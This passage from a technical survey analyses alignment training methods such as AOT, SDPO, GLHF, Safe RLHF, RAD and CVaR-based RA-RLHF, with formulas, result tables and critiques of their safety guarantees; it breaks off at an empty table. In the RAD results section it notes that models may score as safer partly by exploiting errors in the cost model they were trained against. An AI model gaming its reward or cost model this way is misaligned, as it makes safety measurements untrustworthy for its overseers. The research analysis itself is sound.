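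The hinge penalty has the same gradient for small and large violations, which tends to eliminate most of them and leave a few. The squared hinge's gradient is proportional to the size of the violation, so it weakens as violations shrink, and many small ones may remain. Adding a margin, so that $h(d)=\max(\beta-d,0)^2$, keeps the gradient nonzero when the preferred and rejected quantiles are about equal. The logistic penalty behaves like the hinge for large violations, but it also continues to widen gaps that are already positive.

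In the experiments, the logistic penalty gave answers of better general quality than the squared hinge with a margin or a squared error like IPO's. But for rare, deep violations it has the same weakness as the unsquared hinge, because its value grows only in proportion to the shortfall.

### The bound on unseen data

Melnyk and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the result of training carries over to new data. Write $\mathrm{OT}_h(\pi)$ for the penalty of policy $\pi$ over the true distribution of preferred and rejected responses. Let $\hat\pi_n$ be the policy with the lowest penalty on $n$ samples of each kind, and $\mathcal H$ the set of policies that training can reach. Then

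$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{OT}_h(\hat\pi_n)\big]-\min_{\pi\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{OT}_h(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{C}{\sqrt n},$$

so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes that every log-ratio stays between −M and M, which developers can enforce by clipping extreme values. The penalty must be convex and must not change too steeply over that range. The model's parameters must lie in a bounded region where small changes to them cause only small changes in the log-ratios.

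The bound concerns the excess over the best reachable policy, which may itself violate dominance. A stronger version also assumes that some policy in $\mathcal H$ achieves dominance and that $h$ is the squared hinge without a margin. The minimum is then zero, and the expected violation itself shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

This version is weaker than it looks because the untrained model already has the zero violation that training approaches. The proof's assumptions place the reference policy in $\mathcal H$, and that policy satisfies dominance trivially because all its log-ratios are zero. The logistic loss does reward moving away from the reference policy, but only the bound on the excess applies to that loss.

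In the proof, the constant $C$ grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters, $d$. With ten million parameters and $n = 60{,}000$ samples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 13, so the bound would probably exceed the largest value the penalty can take. The result describes how fast the error shrinks but does not give a usable error bound for a particular model. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest penalty on the data, which gradient descent does not guarantee for a large network.

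### Results on a 2024 model

The main experiment, from May 2024, started with Merlinite-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model based on Mistral-7B. Melnyk and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of over 60,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4. The second column of scores uses a different judge and gives the mean and standard deviation over four training runs.

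| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge, four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired AOT | 31.3 | 48.1 ± 0.35 |
| Paired AOT | 29.9 | 46.8 ± 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 45.7 ± 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 39.2 ± 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 33.8 ± 1.23 |
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 28.8 |

Merlinite trained with unpaired AOT was the highest-scoring 7B model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard at the time. Unpaired AOT's lead over DPO and KTO was much larger than the variation between runs, but paired AOT's lead over IPO was not. Both versions of AOT also beat DPO, KTO and IPO on four more base models, with Llama-3-70B as judge. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the differences were mostly small, and KTO did best on school mathematics problems.

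These scores measure whether a judge likes typical answers, so they cannot show what happened to rare harmful ones. Training on BeaverTails came closest to a safety experiment. It raised Merlinite's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 42.0 to 56.3 with unpaired AOT and to 43.5 with KTO. After training on HelpSteer, the two methods scored almost the same, at 45.6 and 45.0. Melnyk and colleagues did not report how often the models produced harmful text, and they state that AOT alone is not enough to make a deployed model safe or secure.

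The main limitation is that AOT's dominance holds between the log-ratios of responses in a dataset, not over how harmful the model's own responses are. A log-ratio measures how much training changed a response's probability. Suppose the reference policy answers a dangerous request with a refusal 4% of the time and with a particular piece of malware 20% of the time, and training changes these figures to 80% and 1%. The refusal's log-ratio is about 3 and the malware's is about −3, so the order is right by a wide margin, but the model still writes the malware in 1% of its responses to that request.

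### When users disagree

AOT and DPO pool everyone's judgements, so neither can distinguish a model that serves all its users from one that serves only most of them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that pooled comparisons may not even identify what is best on average. They assume that each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which $b$ (their $\beta$) multiplies the difference in utilities. A larger $b$ makes choices follow utilities more reliably. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

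Some distortion is unavoidable because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose $b=5$ and 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other response slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so across the population both responses in any comparison are equally likely to be chosen. Yet A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response. If each user gives only one comparison, no amount of data can identify A.

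In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible responses and one comparison per user. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL distance of the reference.

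RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do far worse. They fit one reward function to all users, which Gölz and colleagues describe as the utility of a "mythical user". Suppose $b=10$ and there are three responses, A, B and C. Almost all users (99.97%) value them at 0.1, 0 and 1, and the remaining 0.03% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly every comparison in the data involves C. Response A beats C about 0.027% of the time and B beats C about 0.035% of the time, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps RLHF from moving to C, and the trained policy produces B even though A's average utility is about 330 times higher.

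In this family of examples, the distortion grows exponentially with $b$. The examples require training comparisons that are very different from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. Their bounds are also worst cases, so they do not show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

### Improvement for every user

Even a distortion of 1 would guarantee only the highest average utility, and a policy that achieves it can still make some users worse off. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses stochastic dominance to rule this out. Its method, SDPO, starts from an initial policy and each user's ranking of a set of that policy's outputs. The new policy must give every user at least as high an expected reward as the initial one, under every reward function consistent with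 that user's ranking. Equivalently, for each user and each $k$, the total probability of the user's $k$ favourite outputs must not fall.

A social welfare function combines the rewards of all users into one number, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off user. If every user's expected reward rises or stays the same, so does any welfare function that increases with individual rewards. SDPO can therefore guarantee that welfare does not fall, whichever of these functions is used.

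The method moves probability from one output to another only when every user ranks the receiving output at least as high. Suppose one user ranks four outputs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Both users prefer A and B to C and D, so the method can move probability from C and D to A and B. It cannot move probability between A and B, because the users disagree about which is better.

SDPO goes through the users in random order and gives each user's favourite as much probability as it can take. If the first user goes first, A rises to 75% and B stays at 25%. If the second user goes first, the figures are reversed, so over many random orders A and B average 50% each. Training then moves the policy towards these target probabilities. If two users have exactly opposite rankings, the policy cannot move.

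Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two simulated users both preferred short paths, but only one wanted to avoid certain grey regions. The researchers compared SDPO with a reward-model baseline, trained on a weighted combination of the users' true rewards, and with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which learns from head-to-head comparisons. The table shows rewards as improvements over the initial policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward. To measure dominance, the researchers took 100 new paths and 100 old ones and counted how many pairs they could form in which the user preferred the new path, using each path at most once.

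| Method | User 1 reward | User 2 reward | Combined reward | Matches, user 1 | Matches, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.843 | −0.404 | +0.549 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | +1.800 | −0.223 | +1.772 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | +0.620 | +0.438 | +1.090 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only SDPO improved outcomes for both users, but SPO achieved a higher combined reward. A method that guarantees improvement under every welfare function therefore may not give the best result under a particular one. The SDPO policy came close to dominance for the second user (98.8%) but did not fully reach it. These results come from two simulated users and a simple navigation task, so they do not show how SDPO would perform on a language model with thousands of users. As the number of users grows, unanimous agreement that one output is at least as good as another becomes rarer, which leaves less probability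 for SDPO to move between outputs.

SDPO's requirement is closer to a safety guarantee than AOT's in one respect, because it applies to the policy's own output probabilities, so the probability of each user's least-liked outputs cannot rise. However, it covers only outputs that users have ranked, which will seldom include rare harmful ones.

If half the users want one answer and half want another, any single mix of the two satisfies half of them on average, but a policy that depends on the user's group can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents GLHF, which learns a single such policy. Given enough data, GLHF matches NLHF's distortion limit within every group on a list fixed in advance, even when groups overlap. The error bound depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so getting the same bound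 for a group with 1% of users takes about 100 times as much total data as for the whole population.

In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. Brodkey and colleagues guarantee only each group's average, so individual members can still lose out, which SDPO's requirement would rule out. Both methods define a good response as one that users prefer. If a group prefers harmful answers, a policy that serves that group better may produce more of them.

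## Limiting the cost of a model's outputs, on average and across the whole distribution

Scoring harm separately from helpfulness addresses this problem, because an answer that users like can then get both a high reward and a high cost. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a model to raise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD; Chittepu, Joshi et al., March 2026) also scores cost separately, but it constrains the distribution of costs rather than their average.

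### A cap on average cost

For Safe RLHF, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model in the usual way. The cost model $c(x,y)$ learns from the harm comparisons and the labels together, by minimising

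$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(z_h\,c(x,y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(z_s\,c(x,y_s)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the less harmful one, and each label $z$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers by harm. The second pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Without the second term, only differences between costs would matter, so a limit of zero would have no meaning.

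Training then maximises average reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[c]\le -d$, where $d$ sets a safety margin. Dai and colleagues turn this into a problem without a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[r]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]+d\big)\Big].$$

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ to favor responses with a high value of $r-\lambda c$. Suppose that a detailed answer to a risky question has a reward of 6 and a cost of 8, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. At $\lambda=0.1$, the detailed answer has the higher value (5.2 versus 1.4), but at $\lambda=0.5$ the refusal does (3 versus 2). The Lagrangian method adjusts $\lambda$ during training, which Dai and colleagues found balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed weights they tried between 0.01 and 100.

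Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had exposed the model's weaknesses, so the improvement reflects better training data as well as the constraint.

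A cap on cost inherits the errors of the cost model. In the three rounds, the cost models correctly ordered 74% to 76% of test pairs and correctly classified 85% to 96% of responses as safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticizes them for reacting to alarming keywords more than to meaning. It also points out that the pairwise term can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the other answer in the pair is safer.

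### How safe answers offset harmful ones

In practice, the cap can lower costs across much of the distribution. *BeaverTails* (2023) shows the distribution of Alpaca-7B's costs shifting lower after Safe RLHF. But the cap does not require this, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

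The training signal encourages the model to offset harmful answers with firmer refusals, because $-\lambda c$ is linear in cost. Making a refusal firmer, so that its cost falls from −9 to −12, improves the signal as much as turning a harmful answer of cost 3 into a borderline one of cost 0. Once firm refusals have brought the average cost below the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls, which reduces the penalty for harmful answers. Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer.

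They replace $c$ with $\max(c,0)$, so a safe response contributes zero however safe it is. The average of $\max(c,0)$ is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe response, so requiring a zero average restores the sample-level constraint that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. The penalty's weight can only increase, up to a ceiling. On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92, but 23% of its responses still had a positive cost, compared with 9% under the new penalty. GPT-4, judging a largely different set of prompts, rated 46% of Safe RLHF's responses and 69% of the new method's as safe.

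This stops safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, but an average can still hide a few harmful responses among many safe ones. Models A and B from the earlier example have no negative costs, so $\max(c,0)$ equals $c$ and both still average 1. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found the same effect in simulated robots, whose costs count safety violations and so are never negative. On one navigation task with a budget of 25 per episode, only one of five standard algorithms met the budget on average. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

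An obvious response is to lower the cap. On two of Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, this brought the worst tenth within the limit without ruining performance. On navigation among many hazards, lower caps reduced task performance to about zero and still left the worst tenth far over the limit. When Hounie and colleagues trained a model to rank search results, a stricter average cap did not eliminate the largest violations. In their safety experiment, the worst 5% of test prompts had an average constraint loss of 0.31 under an average cap and 0.09 under a separate constraint for every prompt.

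### Comparing cost quantiles with the reference policy

RAD compares the trained policy's cost quantiles, $Q_\theta(u)$, with the reference policy's, $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)$, pooling costs over prompts and responses. It maximises reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to

$$G_w=\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)-Q_\theta(u),\,0\big)\,du\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The weights $w(u)$ are never negative and average 1. When the weights are equal, $G_w$ is the area between the two quantile curves over the range where the trained policy's curve is lower. A multiplier enforces the threshold $\kappa$, as in Safe RLHF.

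During training, both quantile curves come from samples. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the cost model scores them, and the algorithm reads off $N$ quantiles $q_1\le\dots\le q_N$. Matching these by rank with the reference quantiles gives the area exactly, by the sorting argument behind AOT. But the sorted matching jumps when two costs swap places, so RAD uses a smoothed version. It looks for a table of numbers $P_{ij}$, the share of probability moved from trained quantile $i$ to reference quantile $j$, that minimises

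$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\max\big(q^{\mathrm{ref}}_j-q_i,\,0\big)-\chi H(P),$$

where the entropy $H(P)$ is larger when the matching is more spread out. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this by starting from $e^{-\max(q^{\mathrm{ref}}_j-q_i,0)/\chi}$ in each cell and rescaling rows and columns in turn until each adds up to $1/N$. Chittepu and colleagues set $\chi=0.01$ and $\kappa=10$, so the smoothing is slight compared with the improvement they ask for.

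### What the gradient rewards

To increase $G_w$, training must know how each quantile responds to a change in the policy. The exact answer is

$$\nabla_\theta\, q_i=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F_\theta(t)\big|_{t=q_i}}{f_\theta(q_i)},$$

where $F_\theta(t)$ is the share of responses costing at most $t$ and $f_\theta$ is the probability density of the costs. The density is unknown, so Chittepu and colleagues leave it out. The result is a bonus added to each response's reward:

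$$b(x,y)=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,\mathbf 1\big[c(x,y)\le q_i\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Without smoothing, $g_i$ is $w(u_i)/N$ if quantile $i$ is below its reference value and zero if it is above. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes a response more likely if its total reward is higher than that of another response to the same prompt.

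Leaving out the density changes what training rewards. If the weights are equal and every quantile has improved, dividing by the density would make the bonus fall linearly as cost rises, as in Safe RLHF. Without the density, the bonus is $\lambda$ times the share of responses that cost at least as much as the given one, so it depends only on rank. The costliest response in a large batch gets a bonus near zero whether its cost is 8 or 800. Dividing by the density would also give the tail more influence, because the density is small where costs are sparse. The paper's theorem presents the estimator as the gradient, but the derivation shows that it is an approximation that favours the middle of the distribution, where costs are dense.

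### Choosing the weights

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of cost quantiles,

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(u)\,Q_C(u)\,du,$$

in which the weights are nonnegative, average 1 and never decrease as $u$ rises. Equal weights give the mean, and weights that are zero outside the worst fraction $\alpha$ give CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues trained models with seven weightings. The last two columns show how much of the total weight falls on the worst responses.

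| Weighting | Weight at quantile level $u$ | On the worst 10% | On the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (mean) | $1$ | 10% | 1% |
| Wang | proportional to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.7)$ | 14% | 1.4% |
| Linear | $2u$ | 19% | 2% |
| Power | $3u^2$ | 27% | 3% |
| Exponential | $3e^{3u}/(e^3-1)$ | 27% | 3% |
| VaR, smoothed | bell curve around 0.9, width 0.1 | 41% | 3% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | $10$ above 0.9, otherwise $0$ | 100% | 10% |

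$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. VaR is not a spectral risk measure, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none beyond it. The smoothed version spreads its weight over a wide band of quantiles, so it behaves more like a blurred tail average than a single quantile. The Wang weights in the paper average about 2.85 instead of 1, so a threshold of 10 with those weights would require an improvement of only about 3.5 on the scale where weights average 1.

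Even the CVaR weighting gives the worst 0.01% of responses only 0.1% of the total weight. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 responses must therefore have an extremely high cost to affect $\rho_w$ much.

The link between RAD and spectral risk measures is Proposition 2 of the paper. Let $V_w$ be the weighted area where the trained policy is worse than the reference, which the paper calls the reverse violation:

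$$V_w=\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_\theta(u)-Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u),\,0\big)\,du.$$

Then

$$\rho_w(C_{\mathrm{ref}})-\rho_w(C_\theta)=G_w-V_w.$$

Any number $a$ equals $\max(a,0)-\max(-a,0)$. Applying this to the gap at each quantile and averaging with the weights proves that the improvement in the risk measure is the total gain minus the total loss.

### Meeting the constraint while the tail gets worse

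RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the gain $G_w$ but no maximum for the loss $V_w$. Suppose the reference policy's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, each for a quarter of its responses, and training changes them to −3, −2, −1 and 8.

| Quarter of responses | Reference cost | Trained cost | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least costly | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
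| Most costly | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 2, the gain of 3 satisfies the constraint, even though the cost of the worst quarter of responses has doubled. If that cost were 800 instead of 8, the gain would still be 3 and the constraint would still hold, but the average cost would have risen from 2.5 to 198.5. A cap on average cost would have ruled that out, so in this respect RAD's constraint is weaker than the one it replaces.

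Training does somewhat discourage such outcomes. In the example, responses with costs of −3, −2 and −1 receive bonuses of $0.75\lambda$, $0.5\lambda$ and $0.25\lambda$, while those with a cost of 8 receive none and so tend to become rarer. But training discourages a cost of 800 no more than a cost of 8. This effect also weakens as $\lambda$ falls, which happens whenever the constraint is satisfied by a margin.

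The paper's Corollary 3 guarantees that $\rho_w$ falls by at least $\kappa-V_w$, or by at least $\kappa$ if the reverse violation $V_w$ is zero. Chittepu and colleagues expect $V_w$ to approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this. They report only the difference $G_w-V_w$, which does not show how large $V_w$ was.

Constraining the difference instead would be an ordinary cap on $\rho_w$, and the guarantee would follow directly. The cap would rule out the cost of 800 but not the cost of 8, because the average still falls by exactly 2 in that case. A separate limit on $V_w$ would rule out both costs. These would still be training constraints, and confirming that a finished model meets them would require a test on held-out data, like the test of average cost in the high-confidence version of Safe RLHF by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues.

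If all the weight is on the worst quarter, the gain in the example is 0 and the loss is 4, so the constraint fails. But the same problem can recur inside that quarter. Suppose every response in it costs 4 under the reference policy, and training reduces the cost of three quarters of them to 0 and raises the cost of the rest to 20. The gain is 3, so the constraint holds, even though the risk measure it targets, the average cost of the worst quarter, has risen from 4 to 5.

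The weighting also excludes everything outside the worst quarter. If the reference costs are −10, −10, −10 and 4, and training makes every response cost 2, the cost of the worst quarter falls by 2 and the constraint holds with no reverse violation. But the share of harmful responses, those with a positive cost, rises from 25% to 100%.

Even with full dominance, some prompts may get more harmful answers than before because, as with paired AOT, individual cases can get worse while the sorted list improves. Entesari and Fazlyab avoid this by comparing each safety example with itself. With their main settings, the constraint adds up ten times the fall in each safe answer's log-probability, and adds nothing for an answer that becomes more likely. RAD instead adds up improvements and ignores deterioration.

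They tested their method by fine-tuning models on data that was half harmful. For Qwen-3.5-4B on a sentiment task, 34% of responses to harmful prompts were judged harmful, compared with 55% without the method and 35% before fine-tuning. With the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, the share also stayed close to its starting level of 55%. However, the 90% quantile of the judge's harm score rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86 on the three tasks. This rise may be noise, since the spread between runs was 0.03 to 0.06. Still, limiting how many examples get worse does not by itself keep the upper quantiles from rising.

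### Results on a three-billion-parameter model

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, which they first trained to follow instructions. The resulting model served as the reference policy, and 55% of its responses were safe. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails and set Safe RLHF's cap on average cost at −10. Since the reference policy's average cost was about zero, both methods had to lower cost by roughly 10.

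The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds, in per cent. The cost model classified responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each RAD model's response or Safe RLHF's was less harmful.

| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, CVaR | 97 ± 0 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 46.5 ± 2.1 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |
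| RAD, exponential | 96 ± 1 | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 52.2 ± 7.0 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |
| RAD, power | 96 ± 1 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| RAD, Wang | 96 ± 0 | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 49.7 ± 7.4 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
| RAD, linear | 94 ± 3 | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 12.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 |
| RAD, uniform | 92 ± 5 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 22.2 ± 15.0 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| RAD, VaR | 88 ± 10 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 28.6 ± 16.8 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| Safe RLHF | 93 ± 0 | – | – | – |

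With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. CVaR weights give 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, and this difference is well outside the variation between seeds. The interval is about 12 points either way for uniform weights and about 25 for VaR weights, so either could be better or worse than Safe RLHF. Their averages are below Safe RLHF's, although the paper describes RAD models as consistently safer than both baselines.

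Both methods were evaluated with the same cost model they were trained against, so a higher share of safe responses may partly come from exploiting that model's errors more effectively. The meaning of "safe" is also uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues write that they trained the cost model with the standard pairwise loss, which does not fix a zero point, but also that they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which does.

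The most direct evidence about the tail comes from the same cost model. The model trained with CVaR weights had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF in its worst tenth of responses, by 56.6 ± 10.4 on the paper's unnormalised scale, but a higher average cost overall, by 12.5 ± 2.8. The two quantile curves therefore cross, and neither model dominates the other. The CVaR model's responses earned a higher reward than Safe RLHF's less than half the time, so the thinner tail came with some loss of helpfulness.

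The advantage is much less clear on HarmBench, which has an independent judge. CVaR weights win against Safe RLHF 3.7 points more often than they lose. Because wins, ties and losses add up to 100% in every run, the spread of this lead can be calculated from the published spreads, and it is about 14 points. Power weights have the strongest result, a lead of 9.7 points, but their 95% interval runs from about −2 to 21. Three seeds are too few to establish that any of the seven weightings beats Safe RLHF on these prompts. All seven clearly beat the reference policy, with 67% to 77% wins, but so did Safe RLHF, with 68%.

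The two methods also used different learning algorithms. Safe RLHF used proximal policy optimization, which trains an extra network to predict future reward and cost, while RAD used REINFORCE with two responses per prompt. RAD with uniform weights changes the algorithm without favouring the tail, so it could help show which of the two made the difference, but its results vary too much between seeds to tell.

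## Training on the worst fraction of outputs

RAD can put all its weight on the worst tenth of responses, but only in a constraint, which a policy can satisfy even as its tail gets worse. Other methods make CVaR the objective, so training directly raises the average reward of the worst fraction α of outputs, those with the lowest rewards.

### The gradient of a tail average

For rewards, the variational formula for CVaR becomes

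$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold η is the α-quantile of the reward, at the edge of the tail. Gradient ascent can find η by updating it after each response. With α = 0.2, each response that scores below η lowers it by four small steps, and each response that scores above η raises it by one. These steps cancel out on average when one response in five scores below η.

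At the best threshold, a small change in η leaves the value of the formula unchanged, so the gradient for the policy can treat η as a constant:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1[R\le\eta]\,(R-\eta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived this formula in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* and used it to train a Tetris player. Responses above the threshold get no weight. Each response below the threshold becomes less likely, in proportion to how far its score is below the threshold.

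The method fails if it doesn't subtract η from the rewards. In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting a constant from every reward changes only the noise. But Tamar and colleagues show that running the ordinary algorithm on only the worst samples can give an arbitrarily large error. Suppose the two lowest rewards in a batch of ten are 2 and 6, and α is 0.2. The estimated threshold is 6, so the correct weights are −4 and 0, up to a common factor. Without subtracting η, the weights are +2 and +6, so training makes both responses more likely. Subtracting the average of the two rewards instead gives −2 and +2, which still makes the second-worst response more likely.

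### When the worst outcomes score the same

The gradient also vanishes if every outcome in the tail has the same score, because $R-\eta$ is then zero for all of them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated maze. The short route to the target passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The short route has the best average return, and a longer route that avoids the zone has the best CVaR. Early in training, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and all had the same low return. With α at 5%, the tail contained only these episodes, so the algorithm never learned from the few that went well.

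Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is hard to escape. If the worst 25% of episodes have the same return, α is 5%, and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million. They therefore start training at α = 1, which optimizes the average return, and gradually lower α. They also oversample dangerous conditions, such as mazes with guards that impose large penalties, because the standard method discards a fraction 1 − α of every batch. With both changes, they could train at α = 1%, but only in simulators whose conditions they controlled.

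Later work still addresses the same two problems. *Return Capping* (2025) caps high returns instead of discarding the episodes that earned them, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists wasted samples and vanishing gradients as the weaknesses of the standard method.

If a judge labels responses only as harmful or harmless, and more than a fraction α of a language model's responses are harmful, the tail is flat because every response in the worst fraction α has the same score. If fewer are harmful, CVaR is a multiple of the harm rate. CVaR training therefore needs graded scores to do anything that training on the average does not.

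### Risk-averse RLHF

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS 2024, brought CVaR training to language models with a method called risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). The model completes a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the completions, and RA-RLHF updates the policy on only the lowest-scoring share.

That share starts at 100% and shrinks at a constant rate to α, following the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues. In a run of 100 steps with α = 0.4, the algorithm might use whole batches for 30 steps, shrink the share until step 95, and then train on the worst 40% for the remaining steps. The starting model has already learned from positive examples, so early batches contain successes.

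The update is ordinary proximal policy optimization on the selected completions. It subtracts a learned prediction of the return instead of the tail threshold, so the warning from Tamar and colleagues applies. RA-RLHF is a heuristic for raising CVaR and does not estimate the exact gradient of CVaR.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. One task was to finish IMDB film reviews with positive sentiment. The other two were to continue text from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better, and perplexity on the film review task, where lower is better. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

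| Measure | GPT-2 before training | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, absence of toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, absence of toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Film reviews, perplexity | 44.0 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 47.4 ± 0.9 |

RA-RLHF clearly beat ordinary RLHF on the two toxicity tasks. On film reviews the gap was larger but only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from three runs. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, rose by 7%. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward over all test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. In a single run with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, RA-RLHF improved the tail sentiment score from −1.51 to −1.11.

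In these results, "tail" means the worst prompts. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues took the prompts with a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower and averaged the scores of their completions. A model that handled a hostile prompt well 999 times and terribly once would score well on this measure. The results therefore show better typical behaviour on hard prompts, but they do not show whether rare harmful outputs became rarer.

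### One model for a range of risk levels

RA-RLHF fixes α before training, so a developer must train a separate model for each level of caution. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed risk-conditioned RLHF, which trains one model that takes both α and the prompt as input. The model has five sets of small adjustments to its attention weights, and a small network maps α to a mixture of them. Another network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and risk level, and is trained with the balancing rule described above.

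Training used the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is smaller than GPT-2. On a task based on Safe RLHF's data, the score is the negative of a harm cost. The table gives the CVaR of that score at the test levels, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for the trained models.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
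|---|---|---|---|---|
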